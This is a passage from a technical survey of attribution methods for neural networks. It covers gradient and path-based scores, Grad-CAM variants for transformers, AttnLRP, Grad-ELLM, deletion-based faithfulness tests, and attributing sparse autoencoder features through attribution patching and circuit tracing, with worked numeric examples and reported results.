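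They call the 0.99 partly artificial, as they did for their image network, because removing one filter at a time resembles computing a gradient. But a removal can be a large change, and it resembles a gradient only when the head is nearly linear in that feature. The result therefore probably means that each of this classifier's many redundant filters moved the 10 neurons only a little. The score with the higher correlation is still the better choice for estimating the effect of removing one filter.

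Scores can have large errors even when they correlate highly with the removal effects, because correlation ignores scale. In the toy network, the gradient scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the removal effects, but the score for "not good" is twice as large as it should be.

The baselines may also have put conductance at a disadvantage. In the image network, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed a filter by setting its output to zero. If they did the same for text, the removals measured the change from the filter's output to zero, while conductance measured the change from the filter's value when all the word vectors are zero. That value is above zero for a filter with a positive bias, so conductance could disagree with the removals even if the head were linear. Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.99 would then come from the difference in baselines rather than from averaging along a path.

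If the gradient does better because features are removed one at a time, conductance should do better when many are removed at once. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje ran such a test on a handwritten-digit classifier. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons that differed most from their baseline values, reset them all at once, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores.

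| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, with RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The gradient lost its lead, as the defence predicts, but conductance only tied with it. Treating positive and negative inputs separately did reduce the error. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn against generalising from the tie, because gradients can saturate in other networks. The earlier DeepLIFT experiments had suggested that saturation is uncommon on these digits, which made it hard for a path method to show an advantage. A similar test on a text classifier with a nonlinear head would be more informative.

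Lundstrom and colleagues also removed groups of neurons from a large image network. In a convolutional layer, accuracy collapsed quickly when they removed the neurons with the highest average conductance first, and stayed higher than under random removal when they removed those with the lowest first. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference. They compared conductance only with random removal, so the experiment supports conductance but does not show that it beats a plain gradient.

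Conductance did outperform the other methods in a feature-selection test. Dhamdhere and colleagues took four sets of five ImageNet classes, with about 30 training and 20 test images per class. They averaged each filter's score over the training images of a class, kept the filters with the highest averages, and trained a simple linear classifier on only those filters. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all four sets, in per cent.

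| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

This is good evidence that conductance finds filters that help distinguish classes, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a new classifier can use a filter that the original network barely relied on for those images. The abstract of Dhamdhere and colleagues' 2019 published version names feature selection as the empirical evaluation and doesn't mention the removal tests.

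The researchers also looked in the sentiment classifier for negation, which the first hidden unit handles in the toy network. Three filters had high conductance for "not good" in the sentence "this is not good". The researchers then searched about 4,000 other sentences for high conductance in the same filters, and found negations and weakened praise, along with some errors. The filters for "not bad" were more consistent. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that the network has filters dedicated to negation. Their evidence is their reading of the sentences, which makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't test it.

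### What the average costs

Path scores need a baseline, and completeness doesn't help to choose one. Suppose the toy network's features averaged 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 over many reviews, and we use these averages as the baseline. The logit there is zero, as it is when all the features are zero, so the path scores must again add up to 2.5. But the scores are now 2.67 for "not good", −0.38 for "good food" and 0.21 for "slow service". The evidence against "negative" from "good food" has shrunk by more than three quarters, although the text and the network are the same.

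For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero word vectors. They admit that this isn't a valid text, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The choice of baseline sometimes matters little. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the 50 neurons with the highest gradient scores were the same, and in the same order, whether the baseline was zero or values from a contrasting text.

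The points along the path can be unrealistic too. Halfway from zero, every feature has half its actual value, a combination that perhaps no text would produce. The head wasn't trained on such inputs, yet its derivatives there count as much as the one at the real text. A different path may avoid some of these points, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line for integrated gradients. Completeness still holds after any such change, but interchangeable features may no longer be guaranteed equal scores.

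Averaging also takes more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model. In the digit experiment by Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, conductance with 10 steps took 564 seconds and the gradient took about 14 seconds, though they say better batching would narrow the gap.

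Researchers who study hidden neurons have handled this trade-off in different ways. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses integrated gradients and describes gradient times activation as prone to noise when evaluated at one point. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) scores every neuron in models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and uses gradient times activation because it needs only one backward pass.

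Averaging gradients along a path takes little extra compute for a small text classifier. A path that starts at the pooled features requires rerunning only the head, not the filters. If the head has a single hidden layer of ReLUs, like the one in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's classifier, DeepLIFT's ratios give the exact straight-path scores in one backward pass.

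## How is Grad-CAM adapted to transformers?

Grad-CAM needs only feature values and gradients, so its formula works on a transformer almost unchanged. The scores are harder to interpret, though, because a transformer mixes information between words at every layer, so a high score at one word's position may be due to a different word. Some methods trace the scores back to the words, and others change the rules for computing the gradient. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests that delete words, and which method scores best depends on the test.

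### The relevant parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each place in the vector is a channel. A channel has a value at every token, so it corresponds to a feature map in an image network. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the token's vector, so the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and all the updates so far.

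Attention is the step that brings in information from other tokens. From each token's vector, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. To update one token, it compares that token's query with every token's key, which gives a similarity score ai for each token i. Softmax turns these scores into weights λi that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

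o = Σi λi·vi

A layer computes attention several times in parallel, and each copy is called an attention head. This is different from the head that turns features into an output. The layer also has a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, and normalisation steps that rescale each token's vector to a standard size.

In BERT and RoBERTa, every token can attend to the whole text, and a classifier usually uses only the vector of a special classification token at the start. In decoder-only models such as Llama, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the last token's vector determines the next word.

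### Why the image method doesn't carry over

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that if Grad-CAM uses the last layer of a classifier like BERT, the gradient is zero at every actual word, because only the classification token's vector reaches the output. They instead took the last layer's attention weights from the classification token to the words and combined these weights with their gradients. Later comparisons often use this version and call it Grad-CAM.

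The gradients at earlier layers aren't all zero, but a position in those layers no longer represents a single word. In the convolutional news classifier, a score could depend on at most 13 tokens. Hou and Castanon (2023) note in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* that a single attention layer can draw on the entire input. In "the food was not good", the vector at "good" may contain the negation after only a few layers, so a high score there could be due to "not".

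Transformer channels are also harder to interpret than the filters of a text classifier. A channel sums possibly unrelated contributions from many layers and, unlike a max-pooled ReLU feature, can be negative. A negative derivative times a negative value is evidence for the class, so any clipping has to come after the multiplication, whereas Grad-CAM-Text clips before it.

The gradient also has to pass through softmax and normalisation. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable.

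### Decoding hidden layers into words

Hou and Castanon score the positions of a hidden layer and divide each position's score among the words of the text. They multiply each channel's value by its own derivative, without averaging the derivatives over positions, so their "Grad-CAM" is closer to HiResCAM. To divide the scores, they use RoBERTa's language-model head, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining and turns a position's vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

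At each position, the method keeps only the language-model head's probabilities for words that occur in the text and multiplies each by the position's score. A word's final score is the sum of what it receives from all positions, with negative evidence set to zero. Suppose the position of "good" has a score of 2, and the head gives it a probability of 0.6 for "good" and 0.3 for "not". Then "good" receives 1.2 from this position and "not" receives 0.6.

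The method's weak point is its use of the language-model head, which estimates which word fits a position rather than which words supplied the information there. A vector for "good" that includes information from "not" might decode as "bad". Because "bad" isn't in the text, the method would discard its share. The head was also trained only on the last layer's output, so Hou and Castanon have to assume that it works on earlier layers.

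They tested the method by masking the words it ranked as important, and by revealing those words in a fully masked text. On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, decoding layer 7 gave an area under the accuracy curve of 0.609 for masking, where lower is better, and 0.867 for revealing, where higher is better. Grad-CAM at the word vectors gave 0.713 and 0.797, and random importance scores gave 0.770 and 0.748. On news topics, their best layer gave 0.739 and 0.895. Shapley values, which require many runs of the model, did better, with 0.567 and 0.905.

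These were good results for a method that needs one backward pass, but Hou and Castanon compared several layers and highlighted the best ones. On SST-2, some of the competing methods were also explaining a larger version of RoBERTa. Hou and Castanon also counted how many top-ranked words were important for more than one class. Their method had much less overlap than the others, which shows that its scores depend on the class but doesn't show that the model uses those words.

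### Tracking attention through the layers

A second paper by the same three researchers, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, deals with the mixing by keeping a record of it. The record is a table R with a row and a column for every token. At the start, each token's row has a 1 for the token itself and 0 for the others. At each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the attention heads. This gives a matrix Ā, and the table becomes

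R + Ā·R

The update keeps the old R because the running sum carries each token's existing vector forward. After the last layer, the classification token's row of R gives the word scores.

For example, suppose the entry of Ā from "good" to "not" is 0.5 in the first layer, the entry from the classification token to "good" is 0.8 in the second, and all other entries are zero. "Good" then scores 0.8, and "not" scores 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, even though the entry from the classification token to "not" is zero in both layers. Grad-CAM on the last attention map would give "not" a score of zero.

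However, the method can't show evidence against a class, because it removes negative products at every layer. It also doesn't score the hidden features in the feed-forward networks.

### Grad-ELLM: one map for each generated word

Grad-ELLM, a method for decoder-only models, comes from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They adapted it from *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which explains how well a model matches an image to a caption. For each word the model generates, Grad-ELLM does the following:

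1. Run the model on the text so far and take the logit y of the next token.
2. At a chosen layer, find the derivative of y with respect to each channel of the attention output at the last position. These derivatives are the channel weights, wc = ∂y/∂oc.
3. Multiply each input token's value vector by the channel weights, add up the channels, and multiply the sum by a token weight λi. Negative results become zero:

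Hi = ReLU(λi · Σc wc·vic)

4. Add the scores from several layers and normalise them.

The new token then joins the text, and the process starts again for the next one.

Attention acts here as a pooling step, because its output is a weighted average of the value vectors. Like Grad-CAM-Text, Grad-ELLM takes the derivative after the pooling, so it doesn't need to average gradients over positions. If λi were the model's own attention weight, the scores before the ReLU would sum to Σc wc·oc, which is the gradient times activation of the attention output.

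But Grad-ELLM doesn't use the model's own weights. Huang and Chan found softmax too "peaky", so they rescale the similarity scores to run evenly from 0 to 1. The effect can be large, as in this invented example:

| Token | Similarity | Σc wc·vic | Softmax weight | Score | Rescaled weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| was | 0 | −1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
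| slow | 5 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1 | 3 |

"Food" scores about 3% as much as "slow" with the real weights and 27% as much with the rescaled weights. Huang and Chan argue that rescaling reveals tokens similar to the attended ones, which probably carry similar information. That may be so, but the model took hardly any information from "food" at this layer, and a faithful score should reflect that. In their word-deletion tests, the version with the real weights did better on average on Llama, while the two versions differed little on Mistral.

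Grad-ELLM also treats the token weights as fixed, so a word gets no credit for directing the model's attention to another word. It assigns everything in a value vector to the word at that position, although by a late layer the vector contains information from earlier words. Adding up several layers doesn't correct this.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan's other contribution is a pair of tests that modify earlier ones by Zhao and Shan. The originals, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, treat each token's score as a probability. Soft-NS tests sufficiency by keeping a token's vector with that probability and otherwise setting it to zero. Soft-NC tests comprehensiveness by doing the reverse, so it tends to remove the high-scoring tokens. Let D be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after this change, and D0 the distance when every token vector is zero. Then

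Soft-NS = max(0, D0 − D) / D0

Soft-NC = D / D0

Higher is better for both. Keeping the important words should leave the output nearly unchanged, and removing them should change it a lot.

Soft-NS is flawed because a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words. On IMDb movie reviews with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while DeepLIFT kept 20. Random scores therefore reached a Soft-NS of 0.132 and DeepLIFT only 0.087. Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and reached 0.138.

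The new versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the results average a fixed number π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53. The tokens' ranking by score stays the same, and at each π every method keeps or removes the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

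These are the areas for π-Soft-NC on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The "best other" columns give the highest result among seven non-random methods:

| Task | Llama, Grad-ELLM | Llama, best other | Llama, random | Mistral, Grad-ELLM | Mistral, best other | Mistral, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (reviews) | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.436 | 0.497 | 0.420 |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.312 | 0.431 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
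| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 2.398 | 2.228 | 1.888 | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.403 |
| TellMeWhy (story questions) | 0.649 | 0.756 | 0.622 | 0.593 | 0.632 | 0.592 |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 0.797 | 0.812 | 0.663 | 0.645 | 0.765 | 0.615 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest average on both models, but the averages overstate its advantage. On Llama, its lead comes from BoolQ. Without that task, its average would be 0.550, below raw attention (0.567) and value zeroing (0.568), which removes token representations one at a time. On Mistral, it doesn't come first on any task, and its average of 0.520 is barely above DeepLIFT's 0.517. On Llama-3.1-70B, its average was also close to raw attention's, at 0.420 compared with 0.416.

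No single method does best on π-Soft-NS. DeepLIFT had the highest average on Llama, at 0.505, while gradient times activation and the plain gradient tied for the highest on Mistral, at 0.467. Grad-ELLM scored 0.487 on Llama and 0.454 on Mistral.

Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers in Grad-ELLM for each dataset and model on these same tests, while most of the other methods kept their default settings. Grad-ELLM's clearest advantage is speed. A map for an IMDb review took 0.32 seconds on Llama, compared with 45 seconds for value zeroing.

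Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. The model may need a lot of context before any individual word can matter, or the methods may rank their top words in the wrong order. Huang and Chan do not determine which explanation is correct.

### Changing the backward pass

Other methods keep the backward pass but replace the derivative at the steps where it causes problems. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a version that amounts to gradient times activation with a few modified derivatives, so it needs only one backward pass.

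A Grad-CAM score taken just before a model's final normalisation would be almost exactly zero, whatever the token's vector contained, because doubling the whole vector wouldn't change the normalised result. For example, suppose the vector is (3, 4), normalisation divides it by its root mean square of 3.54, and the output is the first number of the result, 0.85. Gradient times activation gives the two channels scores of 0.54 and −0.54, which cancel when added.

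Ali and colleagues, and later Achtibat and colleagues, treat the divisor as a constant. The scores are then 0.85 and 0, which add up to the output. But this ignores the second channel's effect on the divisor. Setting that channel to zero would shrink the divisor and raise the output to 1.41, so its removal effect is −0.57, close to the ordinary gradient score. In a vector with thousands of channels, removing one usually changes the divisor very little, so treating the divisor as constant probably distorts the scores less than in this example.

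Gradient times activation double-counts products. If y = a·b, it assigns the full product to both a and b, for a total of 2y. Attention multiplies weights by values and queries by keys, so AttnLRP gives each factor half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can depend on how the network groups its multiplications. In its example, 2·3·4 = 24, the three factors score 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2·3)·4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2·(3·4). Setting any one factor to zero would reduce the product by the full 24.

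Softmax can saturate inside attention just as it does at the output. With two tokens and attention weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the derivative of either weight with respect to its own similarity score is only about 0.01, even if a large change in the scores would redirect the attention completely. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient can also nearly vanish for another reason. If gj is the derivative of the output with respect to attention weight λj, the derivative with respect to the similarity score aj is

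∂y/∂aj = λj · Σk λk·(gj − gk)

If a review says "slow" twice and both tokens supply the same information, their g values are equal. Attention can move from one to the other without affecting the output, so both similarity scores can have derivatives near zero. The same redundancy kept the gradient from revealing two interchangeable features in a text classifier.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a remedy for saturation that computes the softmax derivative as if the similarity scores were half as large, without changing the model's output. For two tokens whose scores differ by 5, this makes the derivative about five times larger. Ali and colleagues instead stop the gradient at the softmax and pass all the attribution through the value vectors. AttnLRP keeps the softmax derivative but doesn't require the total attribution to stay the same at that step. Achtibat and colleagues argue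 that part of the softmax output belongs to no input, because softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero.

Their main test removes words from the most to the least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measures the area between the two curves. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, where higher is better:

| Method | Movie reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
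|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| LRP that stops at the softmax | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Grad-CAM, last attention map | −0.82 | 2.01 |

Last-layer Grad-CAM did worse than chance on movie reviews, while Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention did well on both tasks. But in a question-answering test on another model, Mixtral, last-layer Grad-CAM put its highest score inside the correct passage (the one containing the answer) 82% of the time, compared with 56% for gradient times activation. Achtibat and colleagues treat this rate as a measure of plausibility.

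*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers, including AttnLRP, lose part of the total relevance because they ignore positional encoding, which carries information about word order.

### Does deleting words test the explanation?

You et al. compared AttnLRP with the version that stops at the softmax, using BERT classifiers. On SST sentences, the correlation between the scores and the effects of removing one word at a time was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the simpler version. But AttnLRP did slightly better when they removed words cumulatively, with a gap between the two curves of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the simpler version.

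They also ranked words by the measured effects of single removals. On the cumulative test with IMDb reviews, this ranking had a gap of 3.14, about half of AttnLRP's 6.36, even though its scores were exactly right about single words. Long reviews probably contain redundancy that single removals miss. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other without being wrong about the model.

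A more basic worry is that the model was not trained on such damaged text, so its output may change because the input is strange, not because the missing word mattered. Hou and Castanon suspect that some competing methods did well in their hiding test by removing words that hold a sentence together. Zhao and Shan designed the original soft tests to reduce this problem, but Huang and Chan admit that a text with some vectors set to zero may still be unlike natural text.

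The BoolQ results suggest that the problem is serious. Llama's π-Soft-NC was well above 1 even for random scores, so blanking part of the input typically changed the output more than blanking all of it. That makes it hard to see the metric as a measure of how much information the missing words carried. Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that reuses the attention weights from the original text, so the model can't redirect its attention when words are blanked. Grad-ELLM's result then fell from 2.398 to 0.675, below the 0.691 for random scores. Much of its lead on Llama thus seems to depend on how the model redistributes its attention when words are blanked.

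Random deletion is a useful control because it damages the text to a similar extent. It is imperfect because deleting "not" makes a text odd in a different way from deleting a comma. Comparing two deletion orders, as Achtibat and colleagues do, also cancels some of the damage they share. Replacing words with plausible alternatives from a second language model gives more natural text, but the result then depends on the replacement. For example, changing "slow" to "terrible" might barely affect the prediction, even if the model had relied heavily on "slow".

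The best check is probably to repeat a test with different kinds of damage. If the same method ranks first each time, its success is unlikely to come from one kind of odd input. Huang and Chan's results don't pass this check. On Llama, Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC, but value zeroing ranked first both when they deleted words outright and when they held the attention weights fixed.

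## How are features inside a large language model attributed to its output?

To score the features inside a large language model, a researcher first has to find them, usually by training a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal state. A feature's gradient score is its activation times the derivative of the output along the feature's direction, and one backward pass scores every feature in a layer. Attention and other nonlinear steps can make the raw gradient misleading, so several methods replace it. Others freeze those steps, which makes the direct effects between features linear but leaves the frozen steps unexplained.

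### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A text classifier's filters can be used directly as features, but a transformer's individual channels are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder expresses a token's vector of channels as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

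The encoder turns the vector x into one activation per feature. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes it in two steps:

p = E·(x − c) + d

f = select(p)

The matrix E has one row per feature, and c and d are learned constants. Each feature's encoder score in p is therefore a weighted sum of the channels plus a constant. The selection rule determines which features are active. ReLU keeps every positive score, JumpReLU keeps each score above that feature's threshold, and TopK keeps the k largest positive scores. All other activations are zero.

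The decoder rebuilds the vector from the activations:

x̂ = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + … + fm·vm + b

Each vi is a unit vector in the direction of one feature. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the model has channels. Training minimises the distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most activations at zero.

### The gradient score of a feature

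The rebuilt vector x̂ is only approximately equal to x. Adding the reconstruction error ε makes the equation exact:

x = Σi fi·vi + b + ε

Suppose fi rises by a small amount δ while the other features and the error stay fixed. The vector x then moves by δ·vi. If g is the gradient of the output y with respect to x, the output changes by about δ times the dot product of vi and g, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. So

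∂y/∂fi = vi · g

gradient score of i = fi · (vi · g)

This is gradient times activation again, with all the model's later layers as the head. The encoder determines fi but isn't used to compute the derivative. One backward pass gives g, and multiplying g by the decoder's directions gives the derivative for every feature at that token.

For example, take a vector with two channels, x = (2.7, 0.6), and let y be the logit for the next word "great". The gradient is g = (1, −2), the constant b is zero, and a ReLU autoencoder has three features:

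| Feature | Encoder score | Activation | Direction | Derivative | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| praise | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| negation | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | −1 |
| complaint | −2.1 | 0 | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 |

Removing "negation" would subtract (0.6, 0.8) from x and raise the logit by about 1. The score for "complaint" is zero because the feature is inactive, although its derivative has the largest magnitude of the three.

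*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient times activation and five other methods to the last layer of a transformer-based classifier for Alzheimer's disease, with and without a sparse autoencoder. To get from features back to the input, it multiplies each feature's score by the derivative of the feature's activation with respect to each input number and sums the results. The paper calls this the chain rule, but it uses a score where the chain rule uses the derivative vi · g. If the score is gradient times activation, each feature's activation enters as an extra factor, which gives strongly active features too much weight. In the two-class task, the autoencoder left the measured stability of gradient times activation almost unchanged. Stability doesn't establish faithfulness, since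 a stable score can still be wrong.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

In the example, the decoder gives x̂ = (2.6, 0.8), so the error is ε = (0.1, −0.2). Its score is ε · g = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The feature scores and the error score add up to 2 − 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, which equals x · g. Even a good reconstruction can miss something that matters for the output. Here the error makes up less than 1% of the squared length of x, but it accounts for a third of the total score because it points in a direction to which the output is sensitive.

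The autoencoder errors in *Sparse Feature Circuits* account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's internal states. *Sparse Feature Circuits* therefore keeps each error as a separate term with its own score instead of replacing x with x̂. This leaves the model's output unchanged and shows anything the autoencoder missed as a contribution from the error. The drawback is that each error term is a whole vector with no description. The errors can't be dropped, because removing them from the tokens' vectors severely disrupted the model.

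Software calculates the error as x − x̂ and rebuilds the vector as x̂ + (x − x̂), so the two copies of x̂ cancel and the derivative with respect to every feature comes out as zero. The researchers therefore treat the error as a constant in the backward pass. This distorts the gradient for earlier layers, so they also copy the gradient at the rebuilt vector straight back to the original one. Calculating g in the unmodified model and taking its dot product with vi gives the same derivative without either step.

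### Estimating many replacements at once

Setting a feature to zero tests what the model does without it. Researchers also often want to know why the model treats two similar texts differently. Activation patching tests this by running the model on one text, replacing one internal value with its value from the other, and measuring the change in the output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, one pair of texts is "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

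Each replacement needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the language model Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron values to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from three passes:

1. Run the model on the first text and store its internal values.
2. Run it on the second text and store those values too.
3. Run one backward pass from the output for the first text, which gives the gradient with respect to every internal value.

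The estimate for each value is its change between the texts times its gradient. For a sparse autoencoder feature with activation fi in the first text and fi′ in the second, this is

estimated change in y = (fi′ − fi) · (vi · g)

Suppose the three features in the example have activations of 0.5, 1 and 2 in the second text. The estimates are then −1.5 for "praise", 0 for "negation" and −4 for "complaint". "Complaint" has the largest estimate in magnitude, although its gradient score was zero, while "negation" falls to zero because it is equally active in both texts. The estimate is a predicted change in the output, so a replacement value of zero gives the gradient score with the sign reversed.

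Researchers usually average the estimates over many pairs of texts. Positive and negative estimates can cancel in the average, as they did when Molchanov and colleagues ranked feature maps, so Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. For texts that don't share a template, *Sparse Feature Circuits* first adds up a feature's signed effects over all the tokens in each text, so opposite effects within a text can still cancel.

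Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to decide which components to test exactly, starting with those that have the largest estimated effects. The exact tests expose inflated estimates, but a component whose estimate is wrongly near zero never gets tested. They designed their two improvements to attribution patching to catch these false negatives. They also replace random groups of the remaining components, which lets them put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed.

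### Repairing the gradient

*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses integrated gradients, with ten points between a feature's values in the two texts, because a single gradient underestimated effects in the early layers. Features that don't depend on one another can share the ten runs, but features in different layers need separate runs because changing an early layer changes the later layers. The amount of computation grows with the number of points times the depth of the network, which the researchers accepted because their models were small.

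Kramár and colleagues correct attribution patching's error in attention with less computation. Suppose an attention head compares one query with two tokens, and the first token's similarity score is 5 higher than the second's. The softmax weights are 0.993 and 0.007. With the query from the second text, the difference becomes −5 and the weights swap. If the output equals the first token's weight, it falls by 0.987. Attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.066, because it multiplies the change in the difference, 10, by the weight's derivative at the starting point, 0.0066.

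Their fix combines the new query with the old keys and recalculates the softmax exactly. It then multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. In the example this gives the correct answer, because everything after the softmax is linear. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. The fix applies to queries and keys, but a sparse autoencoder feature can influence many of both, so Li uses a version that recalculates the attention weights from the changed input.

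The other improvement addresses direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1, an error of only 11%, the estimated total is zero and the component drops out of the ranking.

To recover such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's update. They add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. If the model in the example has four layers and the component is in the first, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, and blocking any other layer gives 0. The final score is 1/3, which is too high for an effect of 0.1 but serves its purpose of getting the component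 tested.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the three passes of attribution patching and replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In practice this means treating parts of the calculation as constants during the backward pass:

| Step in the model | What the backward pass treats as constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | the number that divides the vector |
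| Attention | the attention weights |
| Activation function | the factor that multiplies the input |
| Product of two values | half of the product |

The activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, shows why this can help. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. At x = −0.75, the factor is 0.227 and the output is −0.17, but the curve is near its lowest point, so the derivative is almost zero. Gradient times activation is therefore almost zero too. Treating the factor as a constant instead gives a score of −0.75 · 0.227 = −0.17. This equals the effect of removing the input, since setting the input to zero changes the output from −0.17 to 0.

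The coefficient's accuracy depends on the replacement value. Replacing −0.75 with 1 raises the output by 1.01, but the coefficient predicts a rise of only 0.40. That is still much closer than the gradient's prediction of about 0.001.

Unlike the fix by Kramár and colleagues, the relevance rule holds the attention weights constant, so a query that only redirects attention gets an estimate of zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that their coefficients agreed with exact replacements better than raw gradients did, but they tested only the tokens' vectors and the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward layers, not queries and keys separately.

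### Freezing the nonlinear steps

A feature can affect the output through other features, but a score for its effect on the output doesn't show which ones. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also estimates effects between features, by multiplying the derivatives along the connection. These estimates are only local approximations because the derivatives pass through nonlinear steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) redesigned the calculation to make the direct effects linear.

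One attribution method starts with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward networks and their activation functions. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an internal state, the transcoder imitates a computation. Its features read a token's vector at one layer and predict the outputs of the feed-forward networks at that layer and all later ones. On its own, the transcoder is an imperfect substitute. In an 18-layer research model, the largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the model was very confident.

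To explain one prompt, the method uses a local version of the replacement model. This version adds the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. It reproduces the original output exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active.

An attribution graph then connects the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the output. The connection from a source feature s to a target t is

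As→t = as · ws→t

where as is the source's activation and ws→t is the derivative of the target's encoder score (or of a logit) with everything frozen. This is a gradient score, but a linear one, so the incoming connections add up to the target's encoder score.

Suppose a target feature receives 3 from one feature, −0.5 from another and 0.3 from an error term, so its encoder score is 2.8. This is above the target's threshold of 1, so its activation is also 2.8. Removing the first feature lowers the score by 3, to −0.2, which switches the target off and lowers its activation by only 2.8. The connection's value of 3 therefore matches the change in the encoder score exactly, but not the change in the activation. A path through several features can involve several such thresholds.

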